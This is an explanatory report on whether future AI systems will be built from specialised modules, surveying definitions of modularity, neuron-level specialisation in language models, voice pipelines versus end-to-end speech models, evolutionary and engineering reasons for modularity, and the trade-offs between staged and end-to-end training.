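# Whether future AI systems will be built from specialised modules, and what drives modularity

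## What counts as a module

Modularity in artificial intelligence is the degree to which a system consists of parts that do separate jobs and depend little on one another. Engineers can build a large AI system from specialised parts, each trained for its own job, or train one general network to do everything. Researchers disagree about which design will prevail, and they use the word "modular" to mean several things. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition.

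ChatGPT's original voice mode chained three models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). One transcribed the user's speech, a large language model wrote a reply, and a third turned the reply into sound. This design is a pipeline, a chain of separately trained stages with obvious jobs, each working on the output of the one before. The speaker's tone is lost because only a transcript reaches the language model. A later version, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model that took in and produced sound. That model has no such visible divisions, though parts of it may still specialise in different jobs.

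### Networks, training and cost

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Their basic task is to predict the next token.

Training usually starts from random parameters. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, and works out which slight change to each parameter would reduce that error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions and takes the next batch. This procedure is called gradient descent. End-to-end training applies it to all parts of a system together to improve the final result.

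Developers of large models generally begin with pretraining, a long and expensive training run on a huge amount of general data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples to adapt the model to a task or a style of answering. The result may be a generalist model, which is one network meant for many kinds of task, or a specialist model, which is meant for one task or field.

The developer pays once to train a model and again each time it handles a request. AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, part of a 2021 report by a Stanford study panel, notes that GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to build. Running costs are reflected in prices. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) gives a price of $0.05 a minute for the voice model, excluding the reasoning model behind it.

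### Strict and loose definitions

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave psychology its strict notion of a module in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which lists nine typical features. Such a module deals with a narrow subject matter, operates automatically, has intermediate steps that are not accessible to consciousness, works fast, uses no information beyond its inputs and its own store, and gives simple outputs. It also sits in fixed neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule.

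The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that the restriction on information, which Fodor called encapsulation, matters most. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the viewer's knowledge does not affect the visual system's output. Fodor held that perception and language were modular but reasoning was not, since anything a person knows may be relevant to what that person should believe. He counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine features "to some interesting extent".

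Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) proposed a much looser test, functional specialisation. Under this test, a module is any mechanism specialised for a job, and its other properties depend on that job. They compared modules with organs. Skin, the liver and the aorta all have specialised functions, but no checklist of design features covers them all. Almost everything in the brain passes this test. Barrett and Kurzban accepted that, and thought it more useful to ask what a given system computes than whether it is modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their notion an extreme case of permissiveness and reports a worry that the two camps have been talking past each other.

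Fodor's list fits AI systems badly, since several items concern consciousness or child development. The rest of this report uses "functional specialisation" in Barrett and Kurzban's sense, but without their evolutionary reading of "function". A part is functionally specialised if it matters for some tasks and little for others, whether or not anyone designed or trained it separately. "Module" is a narrower term for a part that does an identifiable job and depends much less on other parts than on its own internal components.

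That added condition comes from the study of complex systems. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak, but not negligible, between them. Each part then behaves almost independently in the short run and responds to the others only in aggregate in the long run. For example, a well-insulated room settles to its own temperature long before the whole building does.

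The same idea can be used to measure how modular a network's wiring is. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes an algorithm that sorts neurons, the network's smallest computing units, into clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. When training ended with a phase that removed connections, the resulting networks were often more modular than about 99.7% of random networks with the same sparsity and distribution of weights. This measure uses only the wiring, so we cannot tell from it what a cluster does.

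### Four properties that come apart

Someone who calls a system modular may mean that its parts have separate functions, that little information flows between them, that developers trained them separately, or that an engineer can replace one without changing the rest. The three-model voice chain has all four properties, but many systems have only one or two.

Parts of a network can develop separate functions even when developers train the network as a whole. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 46 tasks in four fields: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world. For each task they used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference. They then replaced the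 activity of the top 0.1% of neurons for a task with the activity those neurons had produced on the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same field, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other fields.

The separation was sharpest for language. For physical and social reasoning, damage within the field was only about four times the damage outside it. The neurons for all four fields also lay mostly in the same middle and late layers, so an engineer could hardly replace the social reasoning with a better version.

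Individual neurons may be the wrong place to look for modules, because in most language models a single neuron responds to a mixture of features. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) therefore describes searching among weighted combinations of neurons, then removing a candidate module to check whether only the matching ability suffers. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) adds the requirement that a modular network reuse the same weights when it must perform the same operation in two places.

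Speech models are a second case in which a system can work as if it had separate modules without visibly having them. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared models that take in audio directly and answer in text against chains in which a transcriber feeds a language model. Where possible, both used the same language model, so that any difference in results had to come from how they handled sound. On a news-classification task, the speech model Ultravox agreed with its matching chain at 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 96% of the time. Billa also found transcript words in the models' internal states, and performance depended on that text information. So a model without an external transcript can still work much like a transcribe-then-answer pipeline. The close match is not very surprising,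 because Ultravox incorporates an existing text model and the topic of a news item depends on words, not tone. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed with its chain considerably less.

Limited information flow between parts of a network does not guarantee that they have separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and showed each half its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other otherwise. The halves needed to exchange only one bit, odd or even, so each could have specialised in reading its own digit.

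Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction that the network actually had. A standard measure of structural modularity then takes the value

Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p),

which is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and ½ when the halves have no connections between them. At Q = 0.35, or roughly 18% of the possible connections, the halves showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three tests specialisation began to rise only below 1%, about 100 connections each way. The network is tiny and the task artificial, but it is enough to show that a modest bottleneck need not produce specialists.

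Large models can have distinct blocks without distinct functions too. A mixture-of-experts model has layers that contain many sub-networks, only a few of which run for each token. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, disabled groups of these sub-networks in the model Command A+. Of six groups they had registered in advance, only the one for Arabic proved to be a robust functional module.

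Developers have long trained networks separately without giving them separate functions. In an ensemble, for example, they train several networks independently on the same task and average their answers.

Whether an engineer can replace a module depends largely on its interface, the fixed form in which it exchanges information with other modules. Any language model can process written text, so a new speech transcriber will usually work with the language model in an existing voice system. Modules trained together may instead exchange vectors, which are lists of numbers whose meaning was learned during that training, and the numbers from a replacement module will mean something else.

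Specialists can also come to depend on one another. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons competed for inputs and came to specialise. The groups could work alone after sparse training, which sends each input to only some of them, but relied on each other after dense training.

The reverse case, a part that is easy to replace but not very specialised, exists in commercial products. Developers who use GPT-Live-1, OpenAI's voice model, choose which text model does the reasoning behind it, and can use one from another company. OpenAI suggests a model such as Luna for scheduling and GPT-6 Astra for complex customer problems. Developers are choosing between general-purpose models, mainly on cost, speed and depth of reasoning.

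### Levels, and ways of dividing the work

A claim about modularity also needs to specify the level at which the parts are separate. Inside a network, the parts are groups of neurons, layers or combinations of these. At the level of models, they are whole trained networks that pass messages to each other. At the level of products, they are services that different firms may own and sell. K. Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services belongs mainly at this last level.

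A system can become less modular in one part while becoming more modular in another. OpenAI's earlier voice systems relied on a turn detector, a tiny separate model that predicted when the user had finished speaking. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how GPT-Live's voice network, which takes in and produces sound simultaneously, made that detector unnecessary. The same redesign added a large module, a separate language model that handles hard questions while the voice network keeps the conversation going.

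A product can hide whether it runs on one model or several. Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, built a voice service from a chain of four models, using the message format that OpenAI uses for live audio. An outside developer cannot tell from the format whether a service is a chain like this or a single network.

Designers can divide work by stage or by kind of task, which Sun and Guyon call sequential and parallel decomposition. Software that reads signs in photographs commonly divides the work by stage, with one component to find the text and another to read it. Division by kind gives different cases to different components, such as a separate recogniser for each script. Software for documents in many scripts can combine the two, with a first stage that identifies the script and passes the page to the right recogniser.

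When a system is divided into stages, early mistakes pass to later stages and can grow there, a problem that *ChipChat* (2025) describes for voice assistants. But the same paper cites several studies in which chains of strong components were more accurate than single speech models. The boundaries between stages aren't fixed either. *FireRedChat* (2025) presents a design between a chain and a single model, in which one model takes in speech and composes the answer and a separate model produces the voice. A system divided by kind needs a way to choose the right specialist, and has trouble with jobs that belong to two fields.

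### Two expectations

Some people expect specialised parts to prevail in AI, as they have in engineering and in economies. Others expect general learning to take over their functions as computing power grows.

The case for absorption draws on a pattern that Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found in seventy years of AI research. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress plateaus, and methods that use more computation, through search and learning, then overtake these programs. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes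 and the vocal tract, and in vision, deep networks displaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders.

Sutton's essay argues against building human knowledge into AI systems, and it never mentions modules. His argument counts against a voice pipeline whose designers assume that speech must become text before a machine can use it. It applies much less to a specialised component that learned its task from data, or to the divisions that Han and colleagues found in networks that nobody had designed to be divided. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution, a human-designed rule for applying the same small filter across an image.

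AI100 recounts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's objection that every success on Sutton's list had also taken a lot of human ingenuity. The AI100 panel expected limits on computing power and data to push researchers back towards specialised components, and suggested in 2021 that deep learning's dominance might be ending. GPT-Live fits only half of that forecast, because it has separate components for talking and reasoning but both are deep networks.

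## Why evolved and engineered systems divide into parts

Organisms, companies and machines nearly all consist of parts within parts, which is one reason to expect the same of AI. But if organisms are modular because of a pressure that acts on evolution and not on training, they are weak evidence about neural networks. Researchers have proposed four general causes of modularity, each with a simple model. A modular system may lose less work when something interrupts its assembly, let designers try improvements to one part at a time, adapt faster when goals change, or need fewer connections. Neural network training fits the assumptions of some of these models much better than others.

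### Keeping finished work

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds groups of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When he stops to answer the phone, he loses only his work on the current group.

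Suppose an interruption spoils each placement of a part with probability p, and let E(n) be the expected number of placements needed to finish n parts in a row. A watchmaker must first finish n − 1 parts and then place one more. With probability p that last placement fails and the whole job begins again. So

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p·E(n),

which works out as

E(n) = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p.

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million placements to finish one watch. Hora needs 10.6 placements on average to finish a group of ten. Each of his watches takes 111 such assemblies (100 small groups, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,170 placements, so he is about 2,000 times faster.

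Simon himself estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. He counted about five placements for each of Hora's attempts, which is right for interrupted attempts, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and those take ten placements. The factor of two hardly matters, since Simon warned against taking the figure seriously. The result depends much more on p, the chance of an interruption at each placement. With one interruption per thousand placements, the same formula makes Hora only about 1.5 times as fast as Tempus. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, because Hora needs 1,110 placements instead of 1,000.

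Simon used the parable to explain why hierarchies, or systems of parts within parts, are so common in nature. Random combinations form and break up, but the stable ones survive and become parts of larger combinations, so hierarchies are the complex forms that have had time to evolve.

Unlike Tempus, gradient descent works on a complete network from the start. A bad step usually makes the network a little worse, but does not send it back to random parameters. If a machine fails, engineers can restart training from a saved copy. An interruption therefore loses little work, whether or not the network has modules.

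Another of Simon's examples is closer to training. A thief is trying to open a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Blind search would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Each click marks a piece of the work as finished, as Hora's stable groups do.

Gradient descent also gets partial feedback, about every parameter at once. Training can therefore make steady progress without separable parts, even though the best value for each parameter depends on the others and so is never final. Simon's argument applies better to the people who develop an AI system over several years, because retraining can damage abilities that already work, and keeping those abilities in a separate component protects them.

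### Trying out one part at a time

In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006), the management scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark list three purposes for modularity: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to prepare for an uncertain future. The first two mostly concern the limits of human designers, whereas gradient descent can adjust billions of parameters together.

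The option model in the book *Design Rules* (2000) is about preparing for the future. A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something. Similarly, a module lets a designer try to build a better version of one part and keep the old version if the attempt fails. *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, a paper on investment theory, quotes the book's definition of a module, which is close to Simon's near-decomposability.

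Suppose that redesigning a whole system changes its value by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Half of all attempts make the system worse, and the designer discards those. Discarded attempts count as zero, so the right to discard them gives an expected gain of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per attempt.

Now split the system into j independent modules, each with an equal share of the variance, σ²/j. The standard deviation for one module is σ/√j, so the right to replace it is worth 0.4σ/√j. All the modules together are worth

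j × 0.4σ/√j = 0.4σ√j.

With 25 modules, the expected gain is five times as large. The extra value arises because designers can mix old and new parts. A designer who has to accept or reject a whole new car may scrap a much better engine because the new gearbox is bad.

Designers can also make several attempts at the same part. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, treat the value of k parallel attempts as the expected value of the best one. Under the assumptions above, a second attempt raises the expected gain from 0.40 to 0.68 standard deviations, and each further attempt adds less. In a modular system, designers can make the extra attempts at the parts whose outcomes vary most.

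Modularity also has several costs. The model in Clark and Baldwin's *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (2002) accounts for the cost of experimenting on each module and for the module's "visibility", which is roughly how much other parts have to change when it does. It also subtracts the cost of creating the modular architecture.

Testing costs can greatly change the best number of modules. When σ = 100, redesigning the undivided system is worth about 40. If each module costs 4 to test, the best number of modules is 25 and the net gain is about 100. If instead every pair of modules needs a joint test that costs 4, the best number is three and the net gain is about 57.

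The calculation also assumes that the values of the modules can be added together. In practice, a change that improves one part may disrupt another, whose designers then have to respond. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* describes a simulation of design with such interactions. When the simulated designers divided a system too finely, they cycled through designs without improving them. Too much integration was less harmful, although designers then searched little and settled early on inferior designs.

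Gradient descent keeps one current value for each parameter and never compares an old component with a new one, so it does not use the option to keep whichever is better. Developers can use this option between training runs if they can test a part alone and swap it. Businesses that build on GPT-Live-1 can do this with the reasoning model behind the voice, but not with a group of neurons inside the voice network.

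Even for developers, the √j rule holds only if modules succeed or fail independently. If a redesign improves or worsens all the parts together, developers gain nothing by mixing old and new parts, so splitting the system adds no option value. Sutton's history of AI suggests that this may often happen, since the largest improvements came from methods that use more computation, which could well help every part of a system at once.

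### Changing goals with shared sub-goals

Natural selection acts on present performance, so it can't divide an organism into modules to make later changes easier, a benefit that comes only over many generations. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that changing environments can supply a stronger pressure towards modularity, provided the goals change often and each new goal combines the same sub-goals in a different way. Researchers call these modularly varying goals.

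Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, describe this as the leading hypothesis and reuse one of its test problems. A network receives eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side count as objects. In one environment the network must report whether both sides contain an object, and in the other whether either side does. Both goals require it to recognise left and right objects, and they differ only in how it combines the results.

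Suppose one network recognises the two sides separately and combines the answers at the end. When the goal switches from "both" to "either", a few changes near the output are enough. A network that mixes the two sides from the start may need changes throughout. If the goal keeps switching, descendants of the first network will adapt sooner and leave more offspring. In Kashtan and Alon's simulations, networks under varying goals became modular and adapted quickly, while those under a constant goal stayed non-modular and adapted more slowly. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

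Bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which is some evidence that changing environments favour modularity. But *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting Old Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail to appear in other types of network. Nobody knows how many natural environments change in the required way, or how to design suitable training problems for artificial networks.

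Language models are trained on many goals that share sub-goals. For example, translating a contract and summarising it both require understanding it. However, developers usually mix examples of different goals together rather than training on one goal at a time, so the same parameters have to serve all the goals at once. A non-modular solution that handles the whole mixture never has to adapt to a switch between goals, so being slow to change is not a disadvantage.

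*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) offers a closer analogy by studying gene networks that must produce new patterns of activity while preserving old ones. A single genotype has to produce all the patterns under different conditions, as the cells of one body do in different organs. Modules arise because, without them, the changes needed for one pattern would obstruct another. Training one network on a mix of tasks is similar, and could have produced the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found in language models, though their experiment did not test the cause. The argument also applies only if tasks obstruct one another inside a shared network, and tasks that help one another would weaken the pressure towards modules.

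### A price on connections

Clune and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that modularity could be a side effect of pressure to keep wiring short. Nerve fibres take up space, use material and energy, and take time to carry signals, and evolution seems to have kept their total length short. This pressure acts on every organism immediately, whether or not its environment changes.

Populations of 1,000 small networks evolved for 25,000 generations on a fixed task, detecting objects on both sides. In the control runs, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible pixel patterns a network classified correctly. In the other runs, selection also favoured networks with a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The cost counted only a quarter of the time, because in nature performance presumably matters more. Each version ran 50 times.

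To measure modularity, they divided each network into groups and compared the connections inside the groups with the number expected by chance. The standard formula is

Q = Σ [L(c)/L − (d(c)/2L)²],

where the sum runs over the groups, L is the number of connections in the whole network, L(c) is the number inside group c, and d(c) is the number of connection ends in that group. An algorithm looks for the division with the highest Q. If 90% of connections lie inside two equal groups, where chance would put 50%, then Q is 0.4. With two groups, Q cannot exceed ½. Béna and Goodman's formula is this definition applied to two equal halves.

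Clune and colleagues also checked whether the groups matched the task, and how fast the networks adapted when the goal changed.

| Result | Selection for performance only | Selection for performance and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a perfect detector for each side | 0% | 39% |
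| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

A search through the possible networks found perfect scores at many levels of modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favour modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection penalty were modular. The penalty also made good solutions easier to find. For the first task, 110 runs with the penalty produced 50 perfect networks, compared with 320 runs without it. Clune and colleagues suggest this was because networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to get right.

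Several controls support this explanation. Replacing the connection cost with a random second objective did not have the same effect, and neither did making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them. A cost based on the number of connections worked about as well as one based on their length. With a constant goal, the connection cost produced about as much modularity as the most that varying goals produced, and combining the cost with varying goals produced more.

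Penalising connections raised Q even on a task that does not divide into parts, reporting whether any four pixels were black. The increase was smaller there, but it means a high Q alone doesn't show that a network has divided its task sensibly. Networks separated left from right in 56% of runs, which is better evidence of a sensible division.

Connection costs may also explain Simon's hierarchies. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) gave simulated networks a task with parts within parts. Networks without a connection cost did not evolve a matching hierarchy, while those with one became both modular and hierarchical. Hierarchy also helped networks adapt, even when the researchers controlled for modularity.

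However, penalising connections does not always increase modularity. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) reports on reservoir networks, in which training adjusts only the output connections. Evolution greatly reduced the penalty these networks incurred, but the networks that predicted best stayed within a narrow band of modularity. Within that band, networks with lower penalties were not more modular.

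### Wiring costs in trained networks

Removing a connection saves almost no time in ordinary training, because a chip usually multiplies whole blocks of parameters together, and a connection of strength zero takes as long as any other. Connections add substantial time when a network is too large for one machine, because the machines then have to send data to one another.

Developers often use weight decay, a penalty on the squared strengths of all connections. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) shows why this is a poor substitute for a wiring cost. The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on four inputs and four outputs. Each output depended on only one input, so the ideal network would have four separate channels. Ordinary gradient descent found solutions that mixed the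 inputs in early layers and separated them later, and there are many more of these solutions than modular ones.

The researchers then added random noise to the neurons' activity. Noise of constant size did not produce modules, but noise that grew with a neuron's activity did. For a network with one hidden layer, the expected extra error from the noise is

σ² · Σ w² · |h|^α,

where σ sets the strength of the noise, w is the strength of a connection, h is the activity of the neuron that feeds it, and α sets how fast the noise grows with activity. When α is 0, the activity term disappears and the formula becomes ordinary weight decay. A network can then mix its signals without paying more, because mixing leaves the sum of squares unchanged. When α is 1 or 2, strong connections from active neurons are expensive, and the trained networks formed four clear clusters. A version without noise, which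 used the formula directly as a penalty, also led to modules.

In small networks, stronger noise made the modules clearer but the answers less accurate. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task, and this task had only four. Networks that were modular from the start coped better with noise and generalised well beyond their training data, so a modular network can be useful even when training is unlikely to produce one.

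Other recent experiments give neurons positions in space and penalise longer connections more heavily, which is closer to the test by Clune and colleagues. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity kept rising as the penalty grew stronger in networks where it depended on distance, but peaked at a weaker penalty in the other networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied a similar distance penalty to networks that learned to navigate by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. These networks developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement. When the researchers increased the penalty further, the networks came to use only information about the goal, and beyond a certain point their rewards collapsed.

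Ordinary training does not include these penalties. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha (2024) found pretrained networks "highly unclusterable" and had to add a term to the loss function to obtain separate clusters. The pruned networks that were unusually modular had also been specially trained. Neither result rules out functional specialisation, which Han and colleagues found in language models without such additions.

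Modular wiring does not guarantee separate functions either. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that specialisation in their two-part networks also depends on the inputs. It largely disappeared when the two input digits were often the same.

The number of neurons also mattered. When both halves received both digits, they began to specialise only once each was too small to read both digits alone. The networks of Clune and colleagues had at most 14 neurons between input and output, and their left and right patterns varied independently. Both conditions favoured dividing the work. A large language model has far more neurons but also far more to learn, so we cannot tell from its size alone whether it has spare capacity.

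## Training a whole system at once or in separate stages

Engineers can train the stages of a system separately or together. In a pipeline, they train each stage on its own examples, with its own measure of success, and then connect the stages. For example, a speech transcriber learns from recordings paired with transcripts, while the language model that follows it learns from text. In end-to-end training, engineers adjust all the stages together to reduce the error in the final result.

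### What a pipeline loses

Later stages can use only the information that earlier stages pass on. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) notes that the company's original voice pipeline lost information about tone, background noise and multiple speakers. The language model's output was also text, so it could not laugh, sing or express emotion.

Mistakes in one stage also carry over to later ones. If a transcriber writes "sixteen" for "sixty", the language model has no recording to check. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared two pipelines with GPT-Live, OpenAI's single voice network. In 77 calls to each system, a program played recorded lines from a trucking company haggling over freight rates. The pipelines got about 13% of spoken amounts wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-Live. One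 person recorded all the lines, and both pipelines used the same transcriber, so a better transcriber might narrow the gap.

A stage's objective can also differ from the whole system's. Word error rate, a standard score for transcribers, counts every word equally. The two pipelines had word error rates of only 5–6%, but much higher error rates on the amounts, where mistakes cost money in a negotiation. End-to-end training can optimise for whatever affects the final result.

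Removing an interface does not guarantee that a network will use the extra information. Billa found that speech models keep information about tone internally but fail to use it, and suggested that the cause is their training objectives, not their architecture.

### What end-to-end training loses

The intermediate results in a pipeline have known meanings, so engineers can label them, test each stage alone and correct errors between stages. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) credits voice pipelines with greater reliability because developers can edit the text between modules. When a single network gives a wrong answer, it is harder to tell whether the error came from speech recognition or from reasoning.

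Intermediate labels can also reduce the training data a system needs. Suppose a task applies the same unknown rule T times in a row. One learner sees the result of every step, and another sees only the final answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rules, the number of examples the first learner needs does not depend on T. For the second learner, it can grow in proportion to T. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, learning some simple rules from final answers alone is also computationally hard, even when learning a single step is easy.

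Training in separate stages can also make learning harder, if badly chosen stages require work that the final task does not. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a task in which the second step erases whatever the first step computed, so the final answer is always the same. A learner that has to produce only the final answer needs no examples, while one that has to reproduce the first step may need many.

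### Using stages to bound rare failures

The best-known formal argument for training in stages comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), two executives at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* starts with how many examples are needed to test a system. If a system may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs, testers need on the order of 1/ε random examples to check this, because with far fewer they would probably see no failures even if the true rate were twice as high. For cars that must drive safely for many years, 1/ε is enormous.

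Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua solve this by treating an accident as several events that must happen together. Suppose one module detects vehicles anywhere in the camera image, and another responds to those in dangerous positions. The system then fails only if a vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it. They assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than any other vehicle, since dangerous vehicles are close and easier to see. The probability of failure is then at most the product of two larger probabilities, each of which testers can estimate from far fewer examples.

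More generally, suppose a failure requires T events, z₁ to z_T, and the earlier events raise the probability of the next one by at most a factor of c. Then

P(failure) ≤ cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T).

With three events that each have a probability of one in a million, and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

This saves a lot of test data. If testers examine a million random examples and see none of the three events, the paper's formula puts the probability of failure at no more than about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, at 95% confidence and with the same c. If they test only the whole system and see no failures, the corresponding limit is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

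Most of that saving comes from the assumption about c. Fog, for example, might make a camera and a second sensor fail together. If c were 1,000, the bound of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ would rise to 10⁻⁹. Checking c on random driving data would take about as many examples as the method is supposed to save. Engineers could stage dangerous situations instead, but then they would have to show that the situations were realistic.

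To cover the whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the bounds for its modules and then add the probability that the car fails even though every module works. They assume this last term is close to zero, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example. But the term also covers any hazard that the designers forgot to build a module for, and information lost at an interface could also make the car fail while every module works.

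The argument requires only intermediate results that testers can check and that the car's behaviour depends on. Engineers could get these from a network trained end to end if it reported the vehicles it detected and its steering and braking relied on those reports.

### When joint training fails

Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, tested whether gradient descent can train many modules together. In his simplest experiment, a module receives one of ten symbols, passes it through a layer of four neurons and has to reproduce it. One module learns this easily, but when he chained modules together, each added module increased the training effort about tenfold. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations, although the whole chain had fewer than 500 parameters.

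He then put the same modules on top of a network that recognised handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy. With two extra modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four, learning failed completely. Each module's training signal passes through the others, so while they are all still random, none of them gets a useful signal about how to improve.

Another experiment used a simulated robot that had to plan five moves ahead on a grid. One module learned to predict the effects of moves, and another learned to choose them. The planner needs accurate predictions to plan well, and the predictor needs varied moves to learn from. When the two were trained together, they solved the task in 47 of 100 runs. In the other runs, the robot ended up only turning on the spot. Each module learned easily on its own, so training the predictor first on random moves and then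 training the planner solved the problem.

Glasmachers called his examples "somewhat contrived" and did not claim to have a general method for training in stages. His stacked modules also lack the shortcut connections that let signals skip layers in many deep networks.

Large-scale pretraining weakens some of these arguments because developers can begin end-to-end training with parts that already work, whereas Glasmachers' modules started from random parameters. But preparing only one part may not be enough. When Glasmachers gave the digit recogniser well-tuned filters in advance, the version with four untrained modules still learned nothing.

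The theoretical results about intermediate steps also assume that a learner sees either every step or only the final answer. A pretrained language model has usually seen many worked solutions in its training text, so it has learned from intermediate steps even though nobody divided the network into stages. But pretraining does not reduce the amount of testing a whole system needs, because confirming a failure rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples however the developer trained the system.

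### Speech

OpenAI's original voice pipeline took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. OpenAI then trained GPT-4o end to end on text, images and sound, and the average fell to 320 milliseconds. Merging the stages was probably not the only reason, because GPT-4o also ran twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo on text and images in OpenAI's API.

Pipelines have since become much faster, partly because their stages can overlap. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) describes one that starts speaking after about 755 milliseconds, compared with 702 for the speech model Qwen3-Omni. In the freight calls, the median wait for a proper answer was 2.44 seconds with GPT-Live and 2.62 with the faster pipeline, a difference that could be due to chance. Calling an outside tool added about a second in every system, more than any difference between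 them. A pipeline can shorten that delay by starting a likely tool call while the user is still speaking.

Other comparisons favour single models more clearly. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a system for practising difficult workplace conversations. It reports a median delay of 1.4 seconds for Amazon's speech model Nova Sonic 2 and 4.2 seconds for a pipeline built around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pipeline was better at staying in character, though that advantage could have come from its language model. Delay therefore depends on the choice of models and the engineering as well as the number of stages.

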